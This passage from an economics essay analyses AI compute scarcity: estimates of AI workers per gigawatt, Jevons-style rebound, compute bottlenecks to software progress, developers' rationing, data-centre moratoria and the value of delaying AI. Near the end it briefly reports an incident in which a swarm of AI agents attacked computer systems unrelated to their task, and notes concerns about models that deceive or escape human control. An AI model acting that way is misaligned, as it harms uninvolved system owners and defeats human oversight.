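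| Output tokens per joule of chip power | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average load | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Output tokens per hour of human work | 3.1 million | 625,000 | 125,000 |
| Output tokens per eight-hour day | 25 million | 5 million | 1 million |
| **AI workers per gigawatt** | **100,000** | **4.3 million** | **41 million** |

All three cases assume a site full of GB300 chips. The shares of power and the loads are guesses. AgentPerf counts only the power the chips draw, so the first row allows for cooling, networking and other computers. Load matters because, as *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out, tokens cannot be stored, so a chip's idle time at night cannot be used to meet the next day's demand. The low case also assumes a large closed model that takes four times as much computing per token. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5's price is 7.5 times Kimi K2.6's and guesses that half of GPT-5.5's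 price is profit, which implies that it costs nearly four times as much to run.

The high case is 400 times the low one. Uncertainty about tokens per working day accounts for a factor of 25, more than all the other assumptions combined.

Revenue gives a check on these estimates. Huang put the revenue of a one-gigawatt site at $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. If each AI worker costs $300 a day, the site can support about 365,000 of them. At Kimi's prices, a worker's 5 million output tokens a day cost about $60, so the site can support 1.8 million workers. Both totals fall between the low and middle cases, so the middle case is probably too optimistic for today's best models.

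At the end of 2025 the world's AI chips needed about 18 GW. If all of that power ran GB300s, it could support 78 million AI workers in the middle case, about 2 per cent of the roughly 3.6 billion people with jobs. If better software tripled the work per chip every year, and tokens per task stayed the same, the same 18 GW could match the entire human workforce in about three and a half years. This would take about seven years in the low case and less than a year and a half in the high case. These times apply only to the computing, because a lot of human work is physical and needs machines as well as chips.

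### The rebound effect

In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper steam power. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) apply his argument to AI and warn that more efficient models may not reduce the resources AI consumes.

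Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand. If efficiency doubles and the price of AI work halves, an elasticity of −1 means that people buy exactly twice as much work, so compute use stays the same. More generally, if $e$ is work per unit of compute and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity without its minus sign,

$$\text{compute used} \propto e^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

| Elasticity | Where it comes from | AI work if efficiency doubles | Compute used |
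|---|---|---|---|
| −0.78 | An estimate from OpenRouter | Up 72% | Down 14% |
| −1 | Break-even | Doubles | Unchanged |
| −1.42 | A simulation | Up 168% | Up 34% |

The first estimate is by Lisk (2026), who used 27 weeks of OpenRouter data and grouped models into broader products. Demirer and colleagues compared day-to-day price differences between companies that offer the same model and found elasticities just above one in size. They still expect little Jevons effect in the short run. Users who switch to a cheaper supplier increase its sales without increasing total demand, so total demand must respond less to price than these elasticities suggest.

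The same problem arose with OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026. Daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, but the discounted models took most of their added share from other developers' models.

The simulated figure comes from *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026). The paper argues that when tokens become cheap, companies redesign their software around agents that reason for longer and use more tools, so each task takes more compute. This redesign takes months, so estimates from daily price changes cannot capture it. Long-run demand is therefore likely to respond more strongly to prices than Demirer and colleagues estimate, though a simulation cannot show by how much.

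When compute is scarce, delegation can grow with efficiency whatever the elasticity $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, efficiency gains reduce the demand for compute and the shortage eases. If it is above 1, demand for compute keeps growing and the shortage persists, but chips running at capacity do more work than before, so delegation can still grow fast. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this second situation, in which computing becomes more efficient but stays congested.

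### Is demand outrunning supply?

Demand for tokens is growing tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips could produce with a fixed model is growing 3.4-fold. Two Epoch AI researchers estimated demand in spring 2026 at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With 25,000-token prompts, GB200 and GB300 chips alone could supply 6 billion a second, more than the upper estimate of demand. At those growth rates, demand would take between a few months and about three years to catch up with supply. With 128,000-token prompts, the upper estimate of demand was already eight times the supply.

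The range is so wide because nobody publishes total demand. One estimate covers the 47 per cent of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers who use AI every day, and assumes that they use as many tokens each as Meta's or Apple's staff. The tenfold growth rate is based on the number of tokens processed by Google and by all providers together. These totals mix large models with small ones, and some of the growth happened because prices fell, so demand at a fixed price and quality may have grown more slowly.

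The supply estimate is also conservative, because it assumes the model stays the same. If developers cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, as *The Price of Progress* implies, the world's capacity to produce tokens of that ability grows about tenfold a year ($3.4 \times 3$), as fast as demand. That may help explain why token prices fell in the autumn while chip rental prices rose. Users who need the newest and largest models benefit less, and Epoch AI expects those models to become more expensive while everyday users move to smaller ones.

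### Can software progress feed on itself?

GATE, a model of AI and the wider economy that Epoch AI published in 2025, multiplies physical compute by software efficiency to get "effective compute". Training runs that use more effective compute let AI do more kinds of task, and inference compute determines how much of each it can do. Companies choose how much to invest, and they pay extra to expand quickly. The tasks in the model complement one another, so once AI does some cheaply, total output depends more and more on those that still need people.

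In a model like this, better software can keep automation going after the supply of chips stops growing. Whether software progress itself depends on more chips is disputed.

In the optimistic case, AI systems do research that makes AI software more efficient, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, who improve the software faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this feedback loop may be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If so, AI systems that could fully automate AI development might produce much better ones within months, without new chips. Sceptics reply that researchers have to test their ideas with experiments, which need compute.

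Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the disagreement into one number. They combine research compute $K$ and research labour $L$ into an overall research effort $F$:

$$F = \left[\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily labour can replace compute. When $\sigma$ is high, researchers short of compute can compensate by designing better or smaller experiments. When it is near zero, each experiment needs fixed amounts of labour and compute, so extra researchers just have to wait for compute. The next table shows what happens if the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while compute stays the same, assuming equal weights on labour and compute.

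| $\sigma$ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 330-fold |

If $\sigma$ is 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers could only double the research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that growth could then be explosive only if past discoveries made new ones easier so quickly that even a fixed human team would accelerate without limit, which they consider implausible. If $\sigma$ is above 1, a software explosion is possible, though diminishing returns could still prevent it.

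One study estimated $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, using data on four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the developers bought far more of it per employee. That suggests a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which means compute and labour readily replace each other.

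But the largest models also grew. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, the cost of an experiment rose faster than pay, yet developers spent a growing share of their money on experiments. Under this assumption, the estimate falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

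Neither estimate is very reliable. There are only 27 observations, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The second estimate could be badly wrong, because it is meant to measure how developers adjusted an input that is constant in the data.

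Other evidence is indirect. Epoch AI, in a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, says that no good estimate of $\sigma$ exists for AI research but notes that inputs often complement each other elsewhere in the economy. Estimates from factories may be a poor guide because they come from modest changes in the mix of inputs, while automated research could multiply labour a thousandfold or more. In an online reply, Whitfill suggested that $\sigma$ might fall over time. Progress would then accelerate for a while and stall once researchers had used up the easy ways of saving compute.

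*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* similarly predicts that progress will slow as software nears the limit of what a given amount of hardware can do. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. If it is distant, software could keep improving for many years after a freeze on chips.

Delegation can grow on fixed compute even without an explosion in software progress. If the sceptics are right and a thousand times as many researchers would only double the pace of progress, a threefold yearly gain in software would become ninefold, at least until ideas became harder to find. A chip freeze would do more damage if today's threefold gain already depended on ever larger experiments, because software progress would then slow along with chip supply. The frozen stock of chips would take longer than the 3.5 years in the middle case above to catch up with demand.

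### When organisations are the slowest part

Another objection is that organisations change too slowly to use the chips and software they already have, so neither limits delegation. *Epoch AI's top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) raises the possibility that AI will affect society gradually, over several years or decades, as one organisation after another adopts it.

In software development, where companies have adopted AI fastest, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what a program should do, review the code, test it and agree to release it, and faster coding does not speed up those steps.

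A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose coding takes a share $s$ of the time needed for a release, the other steps take as long as before, and coding becomes 2.8 times as fast. Releases rise by 30 per cent if

$$(1-s) + \frac{s}{2.8} = \frac{1}{1.3}$$

which gives $s \approx 0.36$. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would then rise by only 56 per cent. Real teams can work on several steps at once, so this is a simplification, but it shows why ten times as much compute might hardly increase what such a company produces.

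If organisations are the tightest constraint, a compute shortage does little harm, because the extra capacity would not have led to many more finished products. But the number of finished products is a poor measure of delegation. A company whose AI writes nearly three times as much code has handed over a lot of work, even if it publishes only slightly more software. Use can also grow very quickly among people who know the technology well. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI.

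Slow organisations can also speed up by delegating more to AI. If finished code piles up waiting for human reviewers, for example, a company can let AI review it too. The company would then release more software and need more compute, and people would make fewer of the decisions about what gets released.

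## Which tasks go to AI first when computing power is scarce?

A company that can't get all the compute it wants has to choose which work to give to AI and which to leave with people. If it only wants to keep costs down, it can use the cost comparison from the first section. Leaving out the cost of checking the AI's work, it hands over a task when

$$p\,\alpha < w$$

where $p$ is again the price of a unit of compute, $w$ is the hourly wage, and $\alpha$ is the number of units AI needs to do what a person does in an hour.

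The table applies it to two tasks, with invented figures.

| Task | Hourly wage | Compute needed | AI's cost at $1 a unit | AI's cost at $2 a unit | Break-even price of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing contracts | $120 | 5 units | $5 | $10 | $24 |
| Watching security cameras | $18 | 12 units | $12 | $24 | $1.50 |

At $1 a unit, the company gives both tasks to AI. If the price doubles, AI still reviews contracts for a twelfth of the lawyer's wage, but a guard now costs less than AI, so watching the cameras goes back to a person.

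The break-even price is $w/\alpha$, the wages the company saves per unit of compute. A company with a fixed allowance of compute would rank its tasks by the same ratio. With 1,200 units an hour, it could replace 240 lawyers and save $28,800 an hour, or replace 100 guards and save $1,800 an hour.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI becomes cheap fastest at work whose results can be measured, whatever skill the work takes, so how hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether it goes to AI first. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) predicts that AI will put less pressure on wages where errors are costly, where the law requires a responsible person or where buyers want a human. Costly errors also make checking more important. If a lawyer has to spend 55 minutes checking AI work that would have taken the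 lawyer an hour to do, the company saves five minutes of the lawyer's time, worth at most $10, even if the compute is free.

Wages can adjust too. In the competitive model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace earn exactly what AI costs while companies are switching to AI. Guards in such a market would earn $12 an hour when compute costs $1 a unit. A shortage of compute would raise their pay, and fewer tasks would switch between AI and workers than the table suggests.

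### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, extends this comparison to a whole economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do every kind of work if it has enough compute. The amount of any task that gets done is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

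where $L$ is the human work that goes into it and $Q$ is the compute. Someone who works for an hour therefore saves $\alpha$ units of compute, which can do something else. If each unit produces output worth $A$ elsewhere, the hour is worth $A\alpha$. In the long run, competition moves the wage to that level for people who do the same work as AI. An employer would replace anyone who asked for more, and rivals would outbid an employer who offered less.

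Suppose AI needs 40 units of compute to do an hour of an engineer's work, and each unit earns $1 elsewhere. The engineer then earns $40 an hour. If the world's compute grows a thousandfold, output grows roughly in proportion but the engineer still earns $40, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and supplementary if it can. His tentative examples of bottlenecks include energy, science, logistics, decision making, policing and national security. His examples of supplementary work include the arts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, because the price of that work would otherwise rise without limit, though people may keep doing some of it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people because it pays too little, with wages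 below $A\alpha$, to justify using compute on it.

In Restrepo's model, the economy reaches the same long-run outcome, with abundant compute, whether automation is first held back by algorithms or by scarce compute, but the transition differs. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, AI takes over each task as soon as it can do it, and pay can drop suddenly. If compute is scarce, companies automate each profession's tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least compute, while workers move to the ones that need the most. Wages then change smoothly, and their total rises throughout.

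### What the model assumes

The model assumes that AI can do all work, even a therapist's, with a finite amount of compute, and that compute grows without limit for reasons outside the model. It also assumes that markets are competitive, so people earn what they add to output, and that doubling both labour and compute doubles output.

Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could leave and run an economy without AI that was as productive as the old one. He concedes that this argument fails if another resource is scarce, because the people who left would have to compete with AI for it. He thinks AI would help expand the supply of energy and land, but while electricity is short, workers could earn less than before.

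Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question several of these assumptions in a published reply, *Discussion*. Scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth however much compute there is. The owners of AI could gain so much political power that workers no longer earn what they add to output. Wages have also tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks, so Thompson and colleagues are much less certain that workers will gain.

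Their most relevant objection here is that if AI costs far more than people at many tasks and its cost falls slowly, companies may never find it worthwhile to build enough compute to automate them. They cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The price of a given level of ability in language models has fallen much faster than that, so the estimate may not apply to office work.

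A permanent ceiling on compute would change Restrepo's conclusion. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, shows that people keep doing part of an essential task if replacing them would take more compute than the world will ever have. He expects this to happen with physical work, which can need far more computing than reasoning does. In his example, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 years. These dates are unreliable because he treats an estimate of the world's computing per second as a yearly figure, which understates the supply about 30-million-fold. His result about a compute ceiling doesn't depend on those numbers.

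### How developers rationed capacity

AI companies have rationed computing power mostly through usage limits, because many customers pay a flat monthly fee. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reports that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cover use that would cost $14,000 at the prices OpenAI charges developers. Such a subscriber has little reason to leave any task to a person before reaching the limit.

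The weekly limits that Anthropic announced for its paid Claude plans in July 2025 fell on the people who had delegated the most. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers, and that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan. In an email quoted by VentureBeat, it blamed customers who ran Claude around the clock for straining capacity.

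The shortage got worse in early 2026. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that Anthropic's service for developers was available 98.95 per cent of the time. At that rate, outages would total about 92 hours a year, compared with less than an hour at the industry standard of 99.99 per cent. Some business customers left for OpenAI. OpenAI closed its video app Sora to free compute for coding and business products. According to Tunguz (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "very tough trades" over projects it could not pursue.

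In March, Anthropic made users reach their session limits faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. The company expected about 7 per cent of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan were the most affected, while only about 2 per cent of those on the most expensive plan would notice a difference.

This round of rationing was short. In May, Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data centre and announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it was doubling the five-hour limits for its coding agent on paid plans and ending the peak-hour cuts. Its *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) then raised weekly limits by half for paying subscribers, but not for free users. In late August, however, OpenAI brought back a five-hour cap for ChatGPT Plus users that it had dropped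 earlier in the summer, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026).

Some companies also raised prices. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised its token prices 83 per cent by early 2026, Fast Company Middle East reports. By October, Anthropic was ending large customers' discounts once they used up the amount in their contracts, while OpenAI was cutting prices to win business, according to Parekh. A customer who lost a discount could therefore switch to a competitor before considering giving the work to a person.

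### Research comes before customers

Anthropic kept most of its compute for itself even while it was limiting paying users. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024 (Epoch AI, 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*).

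These developers expect to earn more later from better models than they would now from extra customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes automating AI research as Anthropic's core plan. That plan makes AI research one of the first tasks to get scarce compute.

Restrepo's model gives a reason why this could benefit everyone. It calculates the share of compute that an efficient economy would eventually devote to science:

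$$\lambda^* = \frac{g}{\beta\rho + (1+\beta)\gamma g}$$

$g$ is the growth rate of compute, $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, $\rho$ is how heavily people discount the future, and $\gamma$ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption. With illustrative values of 20 per cent for $g$, 2 per cent for $\rho$ and 1 for $\gamma$, the share is 48 per cent if $\beta$ is 1 and 23 per cent if $\beta$ is 3. The share should start higher if science is initially behind. But Restrepo means research that makes the whole economy more productive, whereas an AI company chooses research that helps it stay ahead of its rivals.

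### Who has the compute

Five developers had about 38 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, assuming a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 6% |
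| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 4% |

The order is uncertain, since DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

The largest buyers have also reserved much of the future supply. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic's commitments total roughly $800 billion, or about 20 years of spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Its agreements with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom cover up to 10 GW, more than half the power that all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. Anthropic also pays extra for immediate, short-term capacity, which made up $5 billion of its $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, an investment research firm.

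Smaller companies get worse terms. CoreWeave raised prices by more than 20 per cent and began requiring smaller customers to sign three-year contracts instead of one-year ones, according to The Decoder. Some cloud providers ask startups to pay up to 30 per cent of a contract in advance, Wallstreetcn reports. A startup that isn't sure it will have customers in three years can hardly commit to a contract that long. Investors have helped some startups get computing power. Y Combinator, which funds young companies, set up a cluster for its own startups in July.

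Even inside a rich company, money doesn't fully determine who gets computing power. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher, then cut one of his teams' computing power in favour of another project. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that he left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

The distribution among countries is even more unequal. About 72 per cent of AI compute goes to the United States and 10 per cent to China, so the United States has about 75 times as much per person as the rest of the world outside China. People abroad can still use American data centres, unless their own laws prevent it. Anthropic notes that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing in their own region to comply with local rules. A hospital in a country with few AI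 chips could therefore face a shortage that a software company in the same country avoids by using servers abroad.

### Which institutions can outbid others?

The next table applies the cost rule to several social functions. Its entries are inferences from wages, budgets and the kind of work involved, not observations of what institutions did in a shortage.

| Function | Ability to pay for scarce compute | What might keep people in the role |
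|---|---|---|
| AI research | Very high: developers control the compute and expect large returns | Little, once AI can run experiments well |
| Software | High: wages are high, and tests check much of the work | Review and responsibility for releases |
| Finance | High: a small advantage can earn a lot of money | Laws that require an accountable person |
| Defence | High: governments can pay without making a profit | Rules about human command |
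| Schools | Low: budgets are fixed | Looking after children |
| Courts | Low: budgets are fixed | Laws that require a judge |
| Care | Low: wages are low | Physical work and patients' wishes |

Many tasks in schools and courts need very little compute, so a low budget limits them less than it might seem. At Kimi K2.6's prices, 800 tokens of comments on a pupil's essay cost about one cent. A teacher paid $30 an hour who spends ten minutes on the essay costs $5, so compute would have to become about 500 times as expensive before the teacher was cheaper. Scarcity therefore wouldn't stop schools and courts from using AI to mark essays or summarise court files.

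Schools would lose out on tasks that use a lot of compute, such as an agent that works with each pupil all day. They could also lose access through rationing, because a school on a free or cheap plan would probably reach its usage limit before a bank with a large contract, even if both wanted AI for the same small task.

### Does scarcity protect human roles?

The optimistic argument is that while computing power is limited, it will go to more valuable uses than doing most human jobs. Computing power used to replace a receptionist can't be used for drug research or software, so its owner will choose those uses instead and the receptionist will keep the job. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this argument.

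The claim that scarce computing power sends less valuable work back to people is supported mainly by theoretical models. During the rationing of 2026, companies did drop less valuable uses of AI, as OpenAI did with Sora, but that isn't evidence that people took over the work. Morales reports that when AI bills rose that spring, firms turned to cheaper Chinese and open models. Tunguz, an investor, predicts that companies will ration the best models by department, with software engineers getting the most, and use smaller models for routine work. These accounts suggest that companies will try cheaper suppliers and weaker models before they give work back to people.

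The argument is also weaker for jobs that need little compute. Restrepo lists customer support as supplementary work, but a chatbot can answer a simple question so cheaply that companies have no reason to wait for compute to become abundant. Scarcity is most likely to protect jobs that would take AI a lot of computing but that people do for low pay, such as the guard's.

### Consequential decisions and fewer hands

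The pessimistic argument starts from the same ranking. If compute goes to whoever pays most, the functions backed by the most money and power get it first. Several of these are on Restrepo's list of bottlenecks, including science, national security and decision making. Most people could keep their jobs while AI took over the work essential to governments and large companies.

That would matter for the disempowerment argument, in which people have influence partly because institutions need them. A government that could fight and keep order with AI would need its citizens less, even if millions of them still worked in hotels and theatres, so the number of jobs left to people would be a misleading measure of their influence. This is an inference from the model and from who can pay, and Restrepo calls his examples illustrative.

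The best direct evidence concerns AI research, which developers have put ahead of paying customers. The case that defence and policing would get priority is more speculative. Companies pay a great deal for routine code, so a high price doesn't mean that a decision is important. Some of the most consequential decisions, such as whether to grant someone bail, need so little compute that officials could delegate them to AI in any shortage.

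Scarcity could also leave AI under the control of fewer people. According to Tunguz, Anthropic limited its newest model to roughly forty organisations in spring 2026, for both security and capacity reasons. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its stock market listing, gives a company owned by its founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust meant to be independent can elect a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule it. When compute is short, the people who run such a company decide which customers wait and how much of it goes to research.

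This concentration has limits so far. The five largest developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and anyone with enough chips can run open models that are only a few months behind the best. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, so its large buyers include more than a handful of banks and governments. If a shortage lasts, long contracts could weaken these limits, because much of the future supply would already be sold when a new competitor arrived. In a glut, the same contracts would burden the companies that signed them, and newcomers could rent chips more cheaply.

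## What is a delay worth, and who can prolong or end it?

If a shortage postpones AI by a year, lawmakers, regulators and the public gain a year to prepare. How much that year is worth depends on how close they are to being ready and on how people use AI in the meantime.

### When a year makes a difference

Laws usually take years to pass, while AI changes in months. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, which he runs. The legislature of Texas, the largest American market for data centres, meets in regular session for about 20 weeks every two years. Its next regular session ends in May 2027, so a one-year delay starting that June would end before the following one began.

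Let $T_r$ be the date when institutions will be ready and $T_c$ the date when AI becomes capable enough to do serious harm. Delaying AI by $d$ years changes the outcome only if

$$0 < T_r - T_c < d$$

Institutions are ready in time without a delay if the gap is negative, and late even with one if the gap is longer than $d$. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 8 years (invented figures). A one-year delay then has a 10 per cent chance of making institutions ready in time when they would otherwise have been late, and a three-year delay has a 30 per cent chance.

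Some preparations can't start until the AI exists, so delaying AI delays them too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone, so researchers had nothing useful to study. Today's models do show such behaviour, so Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on making AI safer could greatly reduce the risk.

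If each year's delay in AI sets preparations back by $\varphi$ years, the condition becomes

$$0 < T_r - T_c < (1-\varphi)\,d$$

On Amodei's account, $\varphi$ was close to 1 in 2023, so a delay would have gained almost nothing. If $\varphi$ is now one half, a two-year delay gives institutions one extra year.

Amodei mainly worries about AI that escapes human control. To guard against gradual disempowerment, people would need to use the time a delay gives them differently, for instance by choosing which decisions must stay with humans and keeping enough people able to make them.

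### When a delay makes things worse

Shortages of power and chips hold back new models more than they restrict the use of existing ones. During the delay, companies can therefore keep handing work to AI, close departments and stop training beginners. If this dependence makes it harder to pass or enforce laws, $\varphi$ can rise above 1. For example, if each year of delay set preparations back by 18 months, a two-year delay would leave institutions a year further behind AI than if there had been no delay.

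A shortage of inference capacity carries less of this risk because it directly limits how much people can delegate to AI. But people, like the accountant in the first section, can stay dependent on a service that lacks the capacity to serve them.

Wider use also teaches people about AI, even without more advanced models. Amodei came to favour a slower pace partly because of a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

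### The overhang argument

A shortage may also make later change more abrupt. According to the overhang argument, algorithms keep improving while chips or power are scarce, so when supply returns, developers have both better methods and suddenly much more compute to run them on. Society would then go through several years of change at once, with less time to adjust than if there had been no shortage.

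The next table shows effective compute (physical compute times software efficiency) during and after a two-year freeze in the number of working chips. It assumes that physical compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year and that software efficiency triples every year, including during the freeze.

| Path | After 1 year | After 2 years | When the freeze ends | 1 year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 7.5 | 56 | 56 | 422 |
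| Freeze, then all the missing chips start at once | 3 | 9 | 56 | 422 |
| Freeze, then normal growth from the frozen level | 3 | 9 | 9 | 68 |

If all the missing chips start running at once after a two-year freeze on chips, effective compute rises more than sixfold and the delay disappears. If growth instead resumes from the frozen level, the delay is permanent, but AI is only about 11 months behind because software improved during the freeze.

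The size of the jump when a shortage ends depends on whether chips can pile up in the meantime. Chips can be stored until a substation is ready, so a power shortage can create an overhang of unused chips, although they lose value in storage. A shortage of chip factories creates a much smaller overhang, because chips that TSMC couldn't make in 2027 won't be available in 2029. Substations also open one at a time, so a sudden national jump would require many sites to get power at once, as might happen if a large state lifted a freeze on permits.

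The argument also requires that software can improve without more chips. If progress depends on ever larger experiments, as sceptics of a software explosion believe, a freeze would hold back software too. The overhang would then be smaller, and the delay would be closer to the full two years.

### How electricity bills led to moratoria

*Limits to AI Growth* treated social harm as having no effect on AI growth, on the view that nobody held companies to account. In 2026, American voters and local governments began to do so, mostly because of electricity bills.

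Arshad describes a Cornell University study which estimated that data centres raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by nearly 20 per cent in California's southern Bay Area and nearly 17 per cent around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30 to 50 per cent of a household bill, so a Dallas household would pay roughly 5 to 8 per cent more if suppliers passed on the whole increase. Across the four grids in the study, data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth, which left about $5 billion for everyone else.

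In this balancing loop, data centres raise electricity bills, higher bills turn residents against data centres, and officials then stop new ones. But the loop depends on bills rather than on how much work people delegate to AI, so a developer who paid the full cost of its grid connection could weaken the opposition without anyone delegating less.

Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reports a survey in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, up from 42 per cent a year earlier. In July, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on new data centres, planned to last a year. At least 127 other American jurisdictions had similar measures. Korolov also cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents or officials blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. At Huang's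 $50 billion per gigawatt, those projects total only 2.6 GW, though their capacity could be several times greater if the project values exclude chips.

Local moratoria have had little effect on construction so far. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports a September estimate by SemiAnalysis that about 20 GW of projects lay inside areas with local restrictions but only 1.5 GW faced delay. Most of the other projects already had legal protection or didn't need the affected approval until after the pause. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 GW, compared with 38 GW due to open in 2027.

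State governments can stop much more. Texas began an audit of its grid connection queue in August and froze state environmental permits for data centres in September. The permit freeze also covers on-site power, which developers usually use to avoid waiting for a slow grid. In October, Oregon stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits until July 2027.

### The November elections

Ohio had 21 of the 41 local measures on the ballot in November. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and five banned all data centres. In a state poll the month before, 71 per cent of respondents favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

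The elections for governor will probably matter more. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Greg Abbott, the Republican who had ordered the freeze, after promising a moratorium until the state passes new laws. Barkin and colleagues calculate that the freeze would last about eight months if it ended with the 2027 legislative session, and close to a year if it ended when new rules took effect. Republicans still control the state senate, so the two parties will have to agree on those rules.

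Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reports that the energy analytics firm Orennia has a higher estimate of the capacity at risk.

| Source | Capacity | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
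| Orennia | 191 GW | Planned capacity at new risk after the elections, mainly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia |
| Thomas | 158.6 GW | Planned capacity in the nine states |
| Barkin and colleagues | About 30 GW | Capacity due in 2028 if every candidate who backed a pause won |

Most of the 191 GW would probably never have opened. In Texas, developers had asked the grid operator for more than 410 GW, but SemiAnalysis expects about 311 GW of that never to be built, according to Wallstreetcn. If the same share of Orennia's 191 GW is speculative, about 46 GW would have opened.

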